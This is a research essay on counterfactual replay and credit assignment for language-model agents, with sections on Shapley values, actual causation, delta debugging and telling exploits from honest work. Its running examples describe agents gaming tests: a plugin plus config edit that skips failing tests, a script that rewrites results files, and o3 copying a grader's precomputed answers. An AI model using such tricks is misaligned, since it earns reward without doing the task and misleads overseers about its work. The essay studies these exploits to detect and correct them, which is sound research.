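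Common random numbers make each pair of runs more informative but don't reduce its cost. If the rewards in the two arms have correlation ρ, the standard error of their mean difference over k pairs is √(0.5(1 − ρ)/k) near a success rate of one half, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. The gain will usually be smaller for a language-model agent than in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator, but shared draws can still remove noise from the environment. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not control the seeds and let 5% of tool calls fail, five copies of the same snapshot differed at 17 of 24 points.

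An experimenter might combine these methods on a rewarded coding episode of 60 steps. Suppose 60 fixed-tail replays show that deleting any one of five actions loses the reward. Running 16 live re-runs per arm for each of those five takes 160 continuations. Another 100 fresh re-runs per arm for the action that seems most likely to matter take 200 more. The total is 360 continuations, compared with 1,920 for 16 re-runs per arm at every step, and the estimate for that one action is far more precise, with a standard error of at most 0.07.

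### Is the compute better spent on training?

An AI developer could instead spend the computing time for re-runs on additional ordinary training. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, published in September 2026, compares the two. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to fix software bugs, either with standard GRPO or with GRPO plus replay.

Their selector gives each step a score:

**score = uncertainty × (1 + 0.6 × type)**

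Uncertainty is the average entropy of the model's choices as it writes the action. The type value is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for editing a file. The selector drops the final submission and any step with an uncertainty of 0.4 or less, and keeps the highest-scoring steps that remain, up to four.

At each selected step, the software restores the sandbox, samples a different action and lets the agent continue once. The credit for the original action is the recorded reward minus the reward of this continuation, so it can only be 1, 0 or −1. The software does not re-run the original action as a control. All other steps receive the usual GRPO credit.

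In one episode, the agent read the test file at its third step and later fixed the bug. In the counterfactual run, it read the documentation instead and failed, so reading the test file received a credit of 1.

Training on 24,000 episodes took 188 H100-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 processor) with standard GRPO and 321 with replay. The agent trained with replay solved 41.7% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for standard GRPO. To compare the methods at equal compute, the researchers continued the standard training until it had also run for 40 hours on the same eight processors. The standard agent had by then trained on 37,824 episodes and solved 36.7% of the tasks. The extra 133 H100-hours therefore raised the score by 0.3 percentage points when used for more standard training and by 5.3 when used for replay.

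Replay's advantage over standard GRPO depends on restoration taking little compute. In shorter runs of 48 H100-hours each, replay reached 36.2% and standard GRPO 33.4%. When the researchers doubled the compute needed for saving, restoring and replaying, replay fell to 34.8%, and when they quadrupled it, replay fell to 33.2%, slightly below standard GRPO. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

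Other methods can also make use of extra compute. SWE-TRACE, which trains with a model that scores the agent's steps, reached 39.1% with 233 H100-hours. It achieved about half of replay's gain with about a third of the extra computing time. The two methods worked better together, reaching 44.9%. Using the replays only to find better episodes to train on reached 34.4%, compared with 36.2% when the replays determined the credit, with equal computing time.

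One continuation per step is enough for training, even though measuring a small effect takes hundreds, because the errors average out over many similar decisions. Suppose the original action succeeds 60% of the time and the alternatives 40%, a true effect of 0.2. Then 36% of comparisons give a credit of 1, 48% give 0 and 16% give −1, so training will sometimes penalize the better action. But over 10,000 similar decisions, the average credit is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.007. The model never sees exactly the same situation 10,000 times, but it can learn from similar ones, and training included up to 96,000 of these comparisons.

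For a single episode, the same credit is very weak evidence. A result of 1 occurs 36% of the time when the effect is 0.2, and 25% of the time when there is no effect and both actions succeed half the time. Observing a 1 therefore multiplies the odds of a 0.2 effect, relative to no effect, by only about 1.4. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* likewise warns that one pair of continuations does not establish what an individual action contributed. In the example above, the agent might have read the documentation and then failed for an unrelated reason.

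The best way to distribute re-runs therefore depends on their purpose. With four replays per training episode, testing four steps once each gave 36.2%, two steps twice each gave 35.8%, and one step four times gave 35.0%. These are again single training runs, so the 0.4-point difference between the first two may be chance, but the results suggest that training benefits from spreading replays over more steps. Someone investigating one episode should instead concentrate replays on a few steps.

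The replay credit also has a built-in distortion. The alternative must differ from the action the agent took, so the reference depends on that action. If the alternative otherwise comes from the agent's own policy, the average credit is

**(average reward after the action − average reward under the policy) / (1 − probability of the action)**

The credit has the right sign, but common actions get too much weight. An action the agent takes 90% of the time receives ten times its ordinary credit. Skipping near-certain steps limits this distortion, but more training data would not remove it. The results suggest it does not do serious harm in practice.

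Finding important steps doesn't always help training. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent on tasks graded by the final state of a database. They either gave each episode's credit to every step or concentrated the same credit on the steps that visibly improved the database. The agent scored 0.522 on held-out tasks before training. After a single update, it scored 0.563 when every step received credit and 0.510 when only the visibly useful steps did. Concentrating the credit on random steps instead gave about the same result, 0.513.

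Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what the grader can detect. In 98% of episodes, all the detectable progress came from one step, the final change to the database. But the agent needed five to eight actions to get there, including looking up the customer and the order, and these lookups got no credit when it was concentrated on the final step. A live counterfactual replay could credit these lookups, because the agent may fail without them, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* keeps ordinary credit on every step it doesn't test. The two results are compatible for these reasons. Shuffling the measured credits among the tested steps would show how much of the 5-point gain comes from knowing which steps mattered.

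## What if several actions earn the reward together, or any one would do?

Testing one action at a time gives too much credit to actions that only work together, and none to actions when any one of them would be enough. For example, a coding agent might write a plugin that skips failing tests, then edit the configuration so that the test runner loads the plugin. Neither step hides the failing test without the other. Another agent might tell the test runner to skip the test and also add a skip marker to the test itself, though either step would have been enough.

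Suppose that each step, when the agent draws it again from its own policy, repeats its part of the exploit with probability 0.3, independently of the other step. Suppose also that the agent never earns the reward honestly. The chances of reward are then:

| | Reward needs both steps | Either step is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps as recorded | 1 | 1 |
| One step re-drawn, the other as recorded | 0.30 | 1 |
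| Both steps re-drawn | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| **Sum of the two single effects** | **1.40** | **0** |
| **Joint effect** | **0.91** | **0.49** |

When the reward needs both steps, re-drawing either one lowers the chance of reward by 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.40, which is more than the 0.91 lost by re-drawing both, and more than the whole reward. When either step is enough, re-drawing one changes nothing, so an experimenter who re-drew only one step at a time would conclude that the reward depended on neither.

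The table keeps the other step as recorded, but in live continuations with an original-action control, the agent chooses the second step afresh whenever the experimenter tests the first. If the reward needs both steps, the first has an effect of 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 and the second an effect of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, which add up to 0.91. If either step is enough, the first gets 0.49 and the second gets 0. The totals are now right, but how the credit is split depends on the order of the steps. The later step gets most of it when the reward needs both, and the earlier step gets all of it when either is enough.

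### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, removes this dependence on order by averaging over every order. Let v(S) be the average reward when the steps in the set S keep their recorded actions and the agent re-draws all the others. With n steps in total, the credit for step i is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]**

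The sum runs over every set S that leaves out step i, and |S| is the number of steps in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the steps in S come before i. The second bracket is what keeping step i adds to S.

With two steps, there are only two orderings, each with weight ½. When the reward needs both steps, each step gets

½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

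When either is enough, each gets

½ × (1 − 0.51) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.245

The credits add up to the joint effect in both cases, 0.91 and 0.49.

Shah checked the estimator in Causal Agent Replay on an artificial three-step process with the same numbers. A bad outcome occurs only if two of the steps both go wrong, and the third step is irrelevant. The estimated credits were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and their sum was 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91. The single-step effects added up to more than the total.

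This is a good test of whether the software computes the Shapley value correctly, but it provides little evidence about real agents. The process has three steps and known probabilities, and the true answer was calculated from the Shapley formula, so the test cannot show that the formula is a good way to assign responsibility. A real agent's later actions also depend on its earlier ones. To evaluate a set that keeps step 9 but re-draws step 3, the harness has to execute the recorded step 9 in a situation where it may no longer work, as in fixed-tail replay.

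### How much does it cost?

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of steps, which is impossible for a 60-step episode. Permutation sampling uses random orderings of the steps instead. For each ordering, the experimenter starts with every step re-drawn, then restores the recorded steps one at a time in that order and measures how much the reward changes each time. A step's average change over many orderings estimates its Shapley value. Shah reduces the noise by pairing each ordering with its reverse, so that a step restored early in one is restored late in the other.

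One ordering of 60 steps takes 61 sets. With 100 orderings and one run per set, the method takes 6,100 runs and gives each credit a standard error of about 0.07 when success rates are near one half. Testing every step separately to the same precision takes about 12,000 continuations of half an episode each, so both methods need roughly the compute of 6,000 full episodes.

Shah re-runs a set each time it appears in a new ordering, because reusing the earlier result would make the credits look more precise than they are. Reuse is safe if the experimenter calculates the uncertainty from the individual runs within each set instead of from the variation between orderings.

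Li and colleagues' method gets more information from each run by updating the credit of every step at once. It re-draws a random set of steps and measures the loss of reward, then applies that loss with a positive weight to steps in the set and a negative weight to the rest. It mostly picks very small or very large sets, because these have the largest weights.

However, many of these runs can be useless when success depends on a long chain of steps. Li and colleagues tested their method on a "combinatorial lock", where the full reward requires the correct action at each of up to 25 positions. Random replacements almost always broke the chain, so most re-runs earned no reward and the estimates became noisier as the chain grew. I expect the same for a coding agent that has to find a bug, fix it and test the fix, since re-drawing half its steps leaves little of the solution in place.

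Narrowing the list first is usually more practical. Five suspicious actions have only 32 subsets. Fixed-tail replay can run each subset once, or live re-runs can try each one 16 times, for 512 runs in total. The experimenter can then calculate the Shapley values exactly from the measured averages. The shortlist should not come only from deleting actions one at a time, because that misses actions that back each other up.

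### Is the equal split a discovery or a convention?

The replays measure the four chances of reward in the first table. The equal split comes from a rule about fairness. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, give four conditions that together leave the Shapley value as the only possible rule. Adapted to steps, they are:

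- the credits add up to the total effect;
- a step that never changes anything gets zero;
- steps that contribute equally get equal credit;
- a step's credit depends only on what it adds to each set, and never falls when those additions rise.

These conditions are reasonable for splitting a bill, but no experiment could show that they are true of causes. Someone who thinks the last step before the reward deserves more blame, because the agent could still have stopped there, would reject the third condition even if they accepted every measurement.

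The credits also depend on how the harness divides the episode into steps. If the experimenter deletes actions instead of re-drawing them, the plugin and the configuration edit each get ½. If the agent had used two commands to write the plugin, one to create the file and one to fill it, each of the three necessary steps would get ⅓. The configuration edit would lose a third of its credit even though it did the same thing.

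Li and colleagues show that the choice of reference policy matters just as much. In a small grid world, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. If the reference acts randomly, the credit is spread almost evenly over the steps and tapers off after the door opens. The spread is even because a random agent would probably get any of the steps wrong. If the reference walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the reference would take them too. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the reference would not make.

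An average also hides whether an exploit needs both parts or works with either one, because with deletion each part gets ½ in both cases. A developer can stop an exploit that needs both parts by blocking one, but has to block both if either is enough. The reward for each set is therefore worth reporting alongside the credits.

### Backup causes and pre-emption

Philosophers and lawyers have long known that "would it have happened anyway?" is a poor test of causation when a backup would have produced the same outcome. They study actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, and usually decide whether something was a cause rather than how much it contributed.

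Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. If one match is enough to burn the forest down, it would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, so the simple test identifies neither as a cause. Halpern and Pearl instead run the test under changed circumstances. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the second. They allow only changes that do not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome.

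Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified this. A set of actions caused the reward if three conditions hold:

1. The agent took those actions and the reward occurred.
2. The reward disappears if the actions are different and some other facts, possibly none, stay frozen *as they actually were*.
3. No smaller set of actions meets the first two conditions.

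Under this version, if either match alone would start the fire, the two matches together are the cause and each is only part of it. If the fire needs both, each match is a cause by itself. The definition therefore distinguishes between the two exploits that the Shapley value treats alike.

It also handles pre-emption, where one cause acts before its backup can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. But if we freeze the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference whichever facts we freeze, so his throw is not a cause.

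A coding agent can take two actions that would each earn the reward, even though only one takes effect. Suppose it configures the test runner to skip the failing test and also installs a script that rewrites the results file if any test fails. No test fails, so the script does nothing. Deleting either action alone leaves the reward at 1, and the Shapley value computed by deletion gives each action ½, even though the script never rewrote the file. To apply Halpern's test, the experimenter deletes the configuration edit and also prevents the script from rewriting the file, because it didn't rewrite it in the original episode. The reward falls to 0, so the edit was a cause. Deleting the script leaves the reward at 1 no matter what else is held as it was in the original episode, so the script was not a cause.

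Fixed-tail replay is already a test of this kind because it freezes the agent's later actions. It can therefore expose a configuration edit that a persistent agent would have made again one step later.

Freezing can also produce odd results. Suppose an agent backs up a source file, deletes the original because it has the backup, and then restores it. In a fixed-tail replay without the backup, the deletion still happens, the restoration fails and the reward disappears. The backup therefore counts as a cause of the reward, although the agent would not have deleted the file without it. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which an assassin poisons a drink only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote. Under every version of the definition, the antidote caused the victim to survive. Halpern responds by adding a judgement about which circumstances are normal. For an agent,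 a live continuation helps because it shows whether the agent would still have deleted the file without the backup.

The verdict depends on which facts the causal model includes. If the experimenter records only the two actions and the reward, nothing distinguishes the configuration edit from the idle script, just as nothing distinguishes Billy from Suzy in a model that omits the fact "Billy's rock hits". Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that this makes judgements of actual causation subjective. Someone therefore has to look at how the reward came about before choosing what to freeze.

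The definitions above also assume that the circumstances determine everything that follows. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) mentions a 2025 extension by Beckers to probabilistic models. The deterministic definitions are enough for a sandbox that replays reliably with a fixed tail.

### Searching for a small set of actions that is enough

Delta debugging finds actions that are enough to produce the result, without dividing credit among them. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) developed it in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* to shrink bug reports. In one case, the Mozilla browser crashed after 95 recorded user actions. Their program found that three were enough: pressing Alt and P to open the print dialog, then pressing and releasing the mouse button on "Print". It also cut the web page involved from 896 lines to one. The two searches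 took 139 automated runs in total.

Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, came even closer to replaying an agent's actions. They applied the search to the statements a small program had executed, using a debugger to skip some of them. The program added and multiplied the numbers from 0 to 5. They found that the starting value of the product did not matter, because the first multiplication was by zero.

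Applied to an agent, the search keeps some of the recorded actions, omits the rest and checks whether the reward is still 1. It works like this:

1. Split the actions into two groups and try each group by itself. If one earns the reward, discard everything else and start again with that group.
2. If neither does, try leaving out one group at a time. If the reward survives, discard the omitted group and continue with the rest.
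3. If that fails too, split the actions into twice as many groups and repeat.
4. Stop when every group is a single action and no single action can go.

Here is the search on an invented episode with the two-part exploit. The agent (1) reads the issue, (2) writes the plugin, (3) reads the source file, (4) makes a partial fix, (5) runs the tests, (6) reads the configuration, (7) edits it to load the plugin, and (8) runs the tests again. The submission stays in place throughout.

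| Actions kept | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4; 5–8 | 0 each | Split into four groups |
| 1, 2; 3, 4; 5, 6; 7, 8 | 0 each | Try leaving out one group |
| 3–8 | 0 | Keep actions 1 and 2 for now |
| 1, 2, 5–8 | 1 | Discard 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1 | Discard 5 and 6 |
| 1; 2; 7; 8 | 0 each | Try leaving out one action |
| 2, 7, 8 | 1 | Discard 1 |
| 2, 8 | 0 | Keep 7 |
| 2, 7 | 1 | Discard 8 |

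The search has already tried actions 2 and 7 by themselves, so it stops. Its 16 different replays show that the plugin and the configuration edit are enough, and that the partial fix contributed nothing.

Removing each of the eight actions in turn would have taken only eight replays here, so searching by groups saves replays mainly on long lists where few actions matter. Zeller gives the limits in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint of the 2002 paper. For n actions, the worst case is n² + 3n tests, or 3,780 for 60 actions. If one action is responsible and every set containing it produces the result, the search needs at most 2 log₂ n tests, or about 12 for 60 actions.

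The search returns a "1-minimal" set of actions, meaning that removing any one of them loses the reward. This need not be the smallest such set or the only one. If the reward can come from actions A and B together or from action D alone, and the list is A, B, C, D, the search tries the first half, succeeds, and returns A and B without testing D. Similarly, if a complete fix and a configuration edit would each earn the reward, the search returns whichever it tries first. Reversing the list would give the other answer, so an auditor could see either an honest episode or an exploit depending on the order.

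The remaining set can contain useless actions. Suppose the agent flips a setting, writes the plugin, flips the setting back and edits the configuration, and the tests crash if the setting stays flipped. Removing only one of the flips leaves the setting flipped and loses the reward, so the search keeps all four actions, although the plugin and the configuration edit would have been enough.

Zeller suggests fixing the cause the search finds, then searching again for others. For an agent, the experimenter can block the actions in the first set and see whether the remaining actions still earn the reward. This finds backups that share no actions with the first set. If two ways of earning the reward share an action, blocking it disables both, so the experimenter should also try blocking one action at a time.

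A shortened list of actions may also earn the reward in a different way from the original. Zeller shrank random text that crashed a Unix formatting program until only a few characters remained. When he also required the crash to happen at the same point in the program, the shortest text was more than 50 characters long. An experimenter can take the same precaution with an agent by checking that the reward is still 1 and that the shortened run executes and skips the same tests as the original.

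Delta debugging relies on each replay giving a reliable result. If chance affects the reward, a single lucky success can make it permanently discard an action that mattered. Live continuations would need many runs per set of actions, so the method is best suited to a fixed tail.

### Effects that pass through other agents

When several agents work on a task, one agent's action can affect the reward by changing the environment or by changing what the others do. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the effect between these two routes. In their main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can overrule it. In one episode where the treatment failed, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and used mechanical ventilation. Giving drugs to raise blood pressure instead would have had an 82% chance of success.

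To measure the part of the effect that passes through later decisions, Triantafyllou and colleagues work out what the AI and clinician would have done after the different treatment. They then apply those decisions to a patient who received the *original* treatment at step 10. This raises the probability of success by 0.374. The remaining 0.446 comes from the treatment's effect on the patient. In a sandbox, the equivalent would be to run the agents after a changed step, record their actions, and then execute those actions after the original step.

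The method defines the second part as whatever remains after measuring the first, so the two add up to the total, but measuring the other part first can give a different split. Suppose success requires both the new treatment and a suitable response to it. The response alone achieves nothing, so this method attributes the whole effect to the patient's state. Testing the new treatment with the original later decisions would also show no effect, and the whole effect would then be attributed to the decisions. The same problem arises when dividing credit between two steps that only work together.

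Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. They need it because the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects can differ from their combined effect, by as much as 95% across 8,728 alternative actions from failed treatments. In the example, 26.5% of the total effect passes through the AI's later reactions. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted those reactions should bear only the other 73.5% of the blame.

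An agent that only gives instructions can get no credit under this method. In another experiment, a language model directed two agents collecting objects. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions in response, but its share of the effect was zero because it could not act on the environment directly. That result would be strange in a system where a coordinating agent makes most of the decisions.

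The method also needs a model of how chance events would have turned out after a different action. Triantafyllou and colleagues had simulators, and they acknowledge that the assumptions they made about the randomness often fail in practice.

### Separating skill from luck

Li and colleagues combine the Shapley value with the episode's recorded chance events. They compare the actual reward with what the agent would have earned if some of its actions were re-drawn, keeping those chance events wherever the situation is unchanged. They test this in the environment described earlier, which has a "skill" branch and a "luck" branch.

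A simplified version with two decisions shows what this does. The agent chooses at random each time, and the recorded coin toss still applies if the agent stays on the luck branch:

| Episode | Credit for choosing the branch | Credit for the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, correct last action, reward 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch, winning coin, reward 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, losing coin, reward 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

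In the first row, re-drawing the last action loses 0.5 of the reward on average, re-drawing the branch loses 0.25, and re-drawing both loses 0.5. Averaging over the two orderings gives the credits shown. On the luck branch, the last action correctly gets no credit. Choosing that branch still gets credit when the coin flip earns the reward, so luck affects the credit in any single episode and cancels out only over many episodes.

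The cancellation makes training more efficient when rewards are noisy. In a 100-step version without added noise, several standard methods learned at least as well as Li and colleagues' method. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method did better than all the others. On the combinatorial lock, it needed fewer episodes than the alternatives but no less simulation overall, because each episode required 16 re-runs.

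These were all small artificial environments, in which the agent can return to exactly the same state after a different action. A language-model agent rarely can, because its history keeps every changed word. So once a re-drawn step differs from the original, the method re-draws every later step too. Suppose only the last of four steps matters, and re-drawing it lowers the chance of reward by 0.8. Re-drawing any earlier step also re-draws the last one, so re-drawing any set of steps has the same effect, and each step gets a credit of 0.2, even though the first three did nothing. Executing the recorded later actions anyway would avoid this, but some of them may no longer work. It would also help to treat two states as the same when their files and running processes match, provided the agent's memory of the changed step does not affect what it does next.

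## Can replay tell an exploit from honest work?

Replay alone can't tell an exploit from honest work. It can show that an episode's reward depended on a step, but honest steps earn reward too. If an agent fixes a bug and the experimenter deletes the fix, the tests fail and the reward disappears. Deleting an edit that hides the failing test has the same result. To call one of these steps an exploit, someone has to know what the task's designers wanted.

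Harmless preparation can also be necessary for the reward. Thaman describes an episode in which OpenAI's o3 had to find certain trace IDs in a 50-megabyte service log. It listed the task folder, noticed a file of precomputed IDs that belonged to the grader, and copied them. Without the listing, o3 would probably not have found the file, so the reward may have depended on the listing as much as on the copying. But agents routinely list folders. When Thaman checked 50 episodes that the benchmark's automatic rules had flagged, three of the flags were wrong, all because the agent had listed a folder of this kind but never used its contents.

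Replay can also make honest work look worthless. In the invented example, deleting the partial fix leaves the reward at 1 because of the configuration edit. The result accurately shows what earned the reward, but it is a poor guide to which work was good.

### Scoring each re-run twice

One remedy is to score every re-run with two graders, the original and a stricter one, and flag any step that raises the first score but not the second. Training experiments already make this comparison for whole answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the test harness. It checks the test result against whether the answer is mathematically correct. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same testbed and defines reward hacking as the gap between the rewards from these two checks. Neither paper applies the comparison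 to single steps of an episode, so the per-step version is an untested proposal.

In the running example, the stricter grader could ignore the agent's configuration and report the fraction of ten hidden tests that pass. Suppose two pass before the agent starts and six pass after the partial fix. Fixed-tail replay would then give these scores:

| Step deleted | Original grader | Stricter grader | Effect on original score | Effect on stricter score |
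|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.6 | | |
| 2, reading the tests | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, the partial fix | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 4, the configuration edit | 0 | 0.6 | +1 | 0 |
| 5, running the tests | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the configuration edit raises the original score without raising the stricter one. The partial fix, which looked worthless before, now has a positive effect.

Ranking steps by the difference between the two effects goes wrong when the graders use different scales. Suppose an honest edit repairs the last of ten failures. The all-or-nothing reward rises from 0 to 1 while the stricter score rises only from 0.9 to 1, so the difference between the effects is 0.9 and the edit looks like an exploit. Checking the two effects separately avoids this.

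Live continuations need more care because the agent can react. The earlier experiment had 16 runs per arm. Here, a run passes the stricter grader only if all ten hidden tests pass. The last row shows a more resourceful agent, which deletes the failing test when it can't edit the configuration. We assume its results with the edit are the same as in the first row.

| What happens at step 4 | Runs that earn the original reward | Runs that pass the stricter grader |
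|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the configuration | 15 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| The agent reopens a file | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| The resourceful agent reopens a file | 14 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

For the first agent, the edit raises the original reward by 0.69 and lowers the stricter score by about 0.13. The 95% interval for the effect on the stricter score is roughly −0.35 to 0.10, so the edit might have helped a little with the real task, but far too little to explain the 0.69 increase.

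For the resourceful agent, the rule would probably not flag the edit, because the agent can use another exploit instead. The second grader helps here only if the experimenter looks at the scores as well as the differences. In the last row, 13 of the 16 runs earned the reward without passing the stricter grader, so the agent must have found another way to get it. The experimenter can read those runs, block the new exploit too, and repeat the replay.

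### When the exploit produces the right answer

A stricter grader of the final result would not catch o3's copying of trace IDs, because the copied IDs were correct. They passed the benchmark's hidden recomputation, and only a separate record of which files o3 had read exposed the exploit.

Replay might not show a step effect either. When Thaman made the grader's files unavailable, the same agent solved the task honestly. So a live continuation without the file might earn the reward as often as the original, giving a step effect near zero. Copying took two tool calls and the honest route takes about eight, so the exploit may have saved effort without changing the reward.

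To test for copying, the experimenter can restore the episode to just before the agent opens the leaked file, replace the IDs in the file with false ones, and replay. If the false IDs appear in the answer, the answer came from the file. A fixed tail is enough if the recorded action was a copy command. If the agent typed out the IDs itself, the recorded action still contains the old ones, so the test needs a live continuation.

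Even this only shows where the answer came from. An agent that copies a value from a legitimate input file would give the same result, so we also need a rule about which files the agent may use, and that rule can be hard to decide. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted reference solutions and tests in coding agents' folders. In one episode without a warning in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full reference solution. It told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. Some people would call that cheating and others would call it reasonable use of the material provided, and re-running the episode would not settle the disagreement.

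### Why not use the stricter grader from the start?

A stricter grader, if one exists, can already show that an episode earned its reward without completing the task. In the running example, a reward of 1 and a hidden-test score of 0.6 are enough to show that something is wrong. If the stricter grader is reliable and takes little compute, developers should train with it.

The stricter grader may be too slow or expensive to run on every training episode. Suppose it is an engineer who needs half an hour per result. Reviewing 24,000 training episodes would take 12,000 hours. Reviewing 40 rewarded episodes, each with its original result and five fixed-tail deletions, would take 120 hours. The saving comes entirely from sampling, because replay multiplies the number of results to review by six.

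Replay locates the problem, which a low score under stricter grading can't do alone. That score might have come from the configuration edit, another suspicious action, or an honest but incomplete fix that passed the original tests. Once the developer knows that the configuration edit earned the reward, they can change the original grader to restore the configuration before running the tests. This repair takes little work and applies to every later episode.

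The last possibility means that a flagged step is not necessarily dishonest. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project by Park at Stanford University, gives an example in which agents had to count how often one string appears in another. They submitted a function that misses overlapping matches. A language model grader gave it 0.8 out of 1, but it failed the real tests. The two-grader rule would flag the step where the agents wrote this function, although a programmer could easily make the same mistake in good faith.

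The stricter grader can also be wrong. If it rejects correct solutions because they use a different function name, the rule will flag honest steps. If it shares a weakness with the original grader, an exploit of that weakness will raise both scores and look legitimate.

### Precise credit can reinforce an exploit

During training, the algorithm acts on the credit from replay without anyone judging the steps. If the grader has a flaw, more accurate credit should help the agent learn to exploit it.

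Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the bug fix. All eight contain the partial fix, but only the two that also edit the configuration earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so GRPO gives every step a credit of 0.75 in the two rewarded attempts and −0.25 in the other six. The partial fix gets a total of 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. The configuration edit appears only in the rewarded attempts and gets 1.5. Ordinary training therefore already reinforces the exploit, but the credit is noisy. If the agent happened to read the changelog in only those two attempts, reading it would also get 1.5, and separating the two steps would take more episodes.

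Replay can separate them within one episode. The edit gets large positive credit, while the changelog gets about zero. The average direction of training is much the same as before, but with less noise the agent may learn the exploit in fewer episodes.

If the reference action comes from the agent's own policy, the exploit's credit fades only after the agent has learned to use it routinely. If the reference must differ from the original action, as in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, the exploit can keep its full credit for as long as the selector tests the step where it occurs.

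Good evidence shows that ordinary training on flawed graders can go badly. In *Countdown-Code*, about 1.2% of the examples the model first learned to imitate were cheating demonstrations. Later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating until the test reward climbed while mathematical correctness collapsed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes models with 4 billion parameters that learned to explain the decisions of access-control rules. An exact program can check every explanation. Training on a more lenient check led to lower true reward than training on the exact one in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs.

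*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), however, compares accounts in which reinforcement learning amplifies a grader's false positives with evidence that it can suppress them. Hacking was more common when the exploit was more universal, but whether it rose or fell during training also depended on the size of the learning steps. A configuration edit that skips tests is about as universal as an exploit can be, since it works on almost any repository with the same test runner.

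None of these three studies uses replay credit. The closest test of how replay credit copes with a bad grader comes from Meng and colleagues, who deliberately flipped some of the grader's verdicts during training. Two thirds of the flips turned failures into successes. The agent had to answer questions and cite complete supporting evidence, and an uncorrupted grader produced these final scores:

| Verdicts flipped in training | Corrected replay credit | Comparison method |
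|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.8% | 33.0% |
| 5% | 36.4% | 32.8% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 32.1% |
| 20% | 30.2% | 30.1% |

When a fifth of the verdicts were flipped, the more accurate credit gave almost no benefit. Meng and colleagues expect wrong verdicts to be the main failure in real use, since no statistical correction can repair a comparison between wrong scores. The experiment does not show whether replay is more vulnerable to wrong verdicts than ordinary training is, because the comparison method also used replays, learning a general scoring rule from them without correcting its errors. Flipped verdicts also differ from an exploit because an agent can learn to trigger an exploit at will.

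Park's project gives evidence in the other direction. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model worked together on coding problems. A smaller model, which never saw the unit tests, read their conversation and code and assigned the reward. Park divided this reward among the agents in three ways and tested the trained teams on 50 new problems, averaging over five training runs:

| How the agents received credit | Smaller model's score | Real tests passed | Gap |
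|---|---|---|---|
| Each got the full team reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The smaller model graded each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Each got the change in score when its contribution was re-drawn | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Counterfactual credit almost eliminated the gap, although by the argument above it should have taught the agents to get high scores from the weak grader faster. One explanation is that the grader gave high scores to any plausible-looking code. Replacing an agent's contribution with another plausible one would then have left the score unchanged, so the agent would have received no credit for looking plausible. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO also compares each episode with others on the same task, which should remove much of the same error.

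The result is hard to interpret, partly because Park assigned credit to agents rather than steps. The grader also gave higher scores to good presentation in general, so there was no single action to discover. As Park describes the update, it multiplies an agent's credit by the team's advantage. If an agent lowers the score in a below-average episode, both numbers are negative, so their product is positive and the update would reinforce what the agent did. If the code works that way, the experiment did not test counterfactual credit in its usual form. The result is still evidence against the assumption that precise credit always makes exploitation worse.

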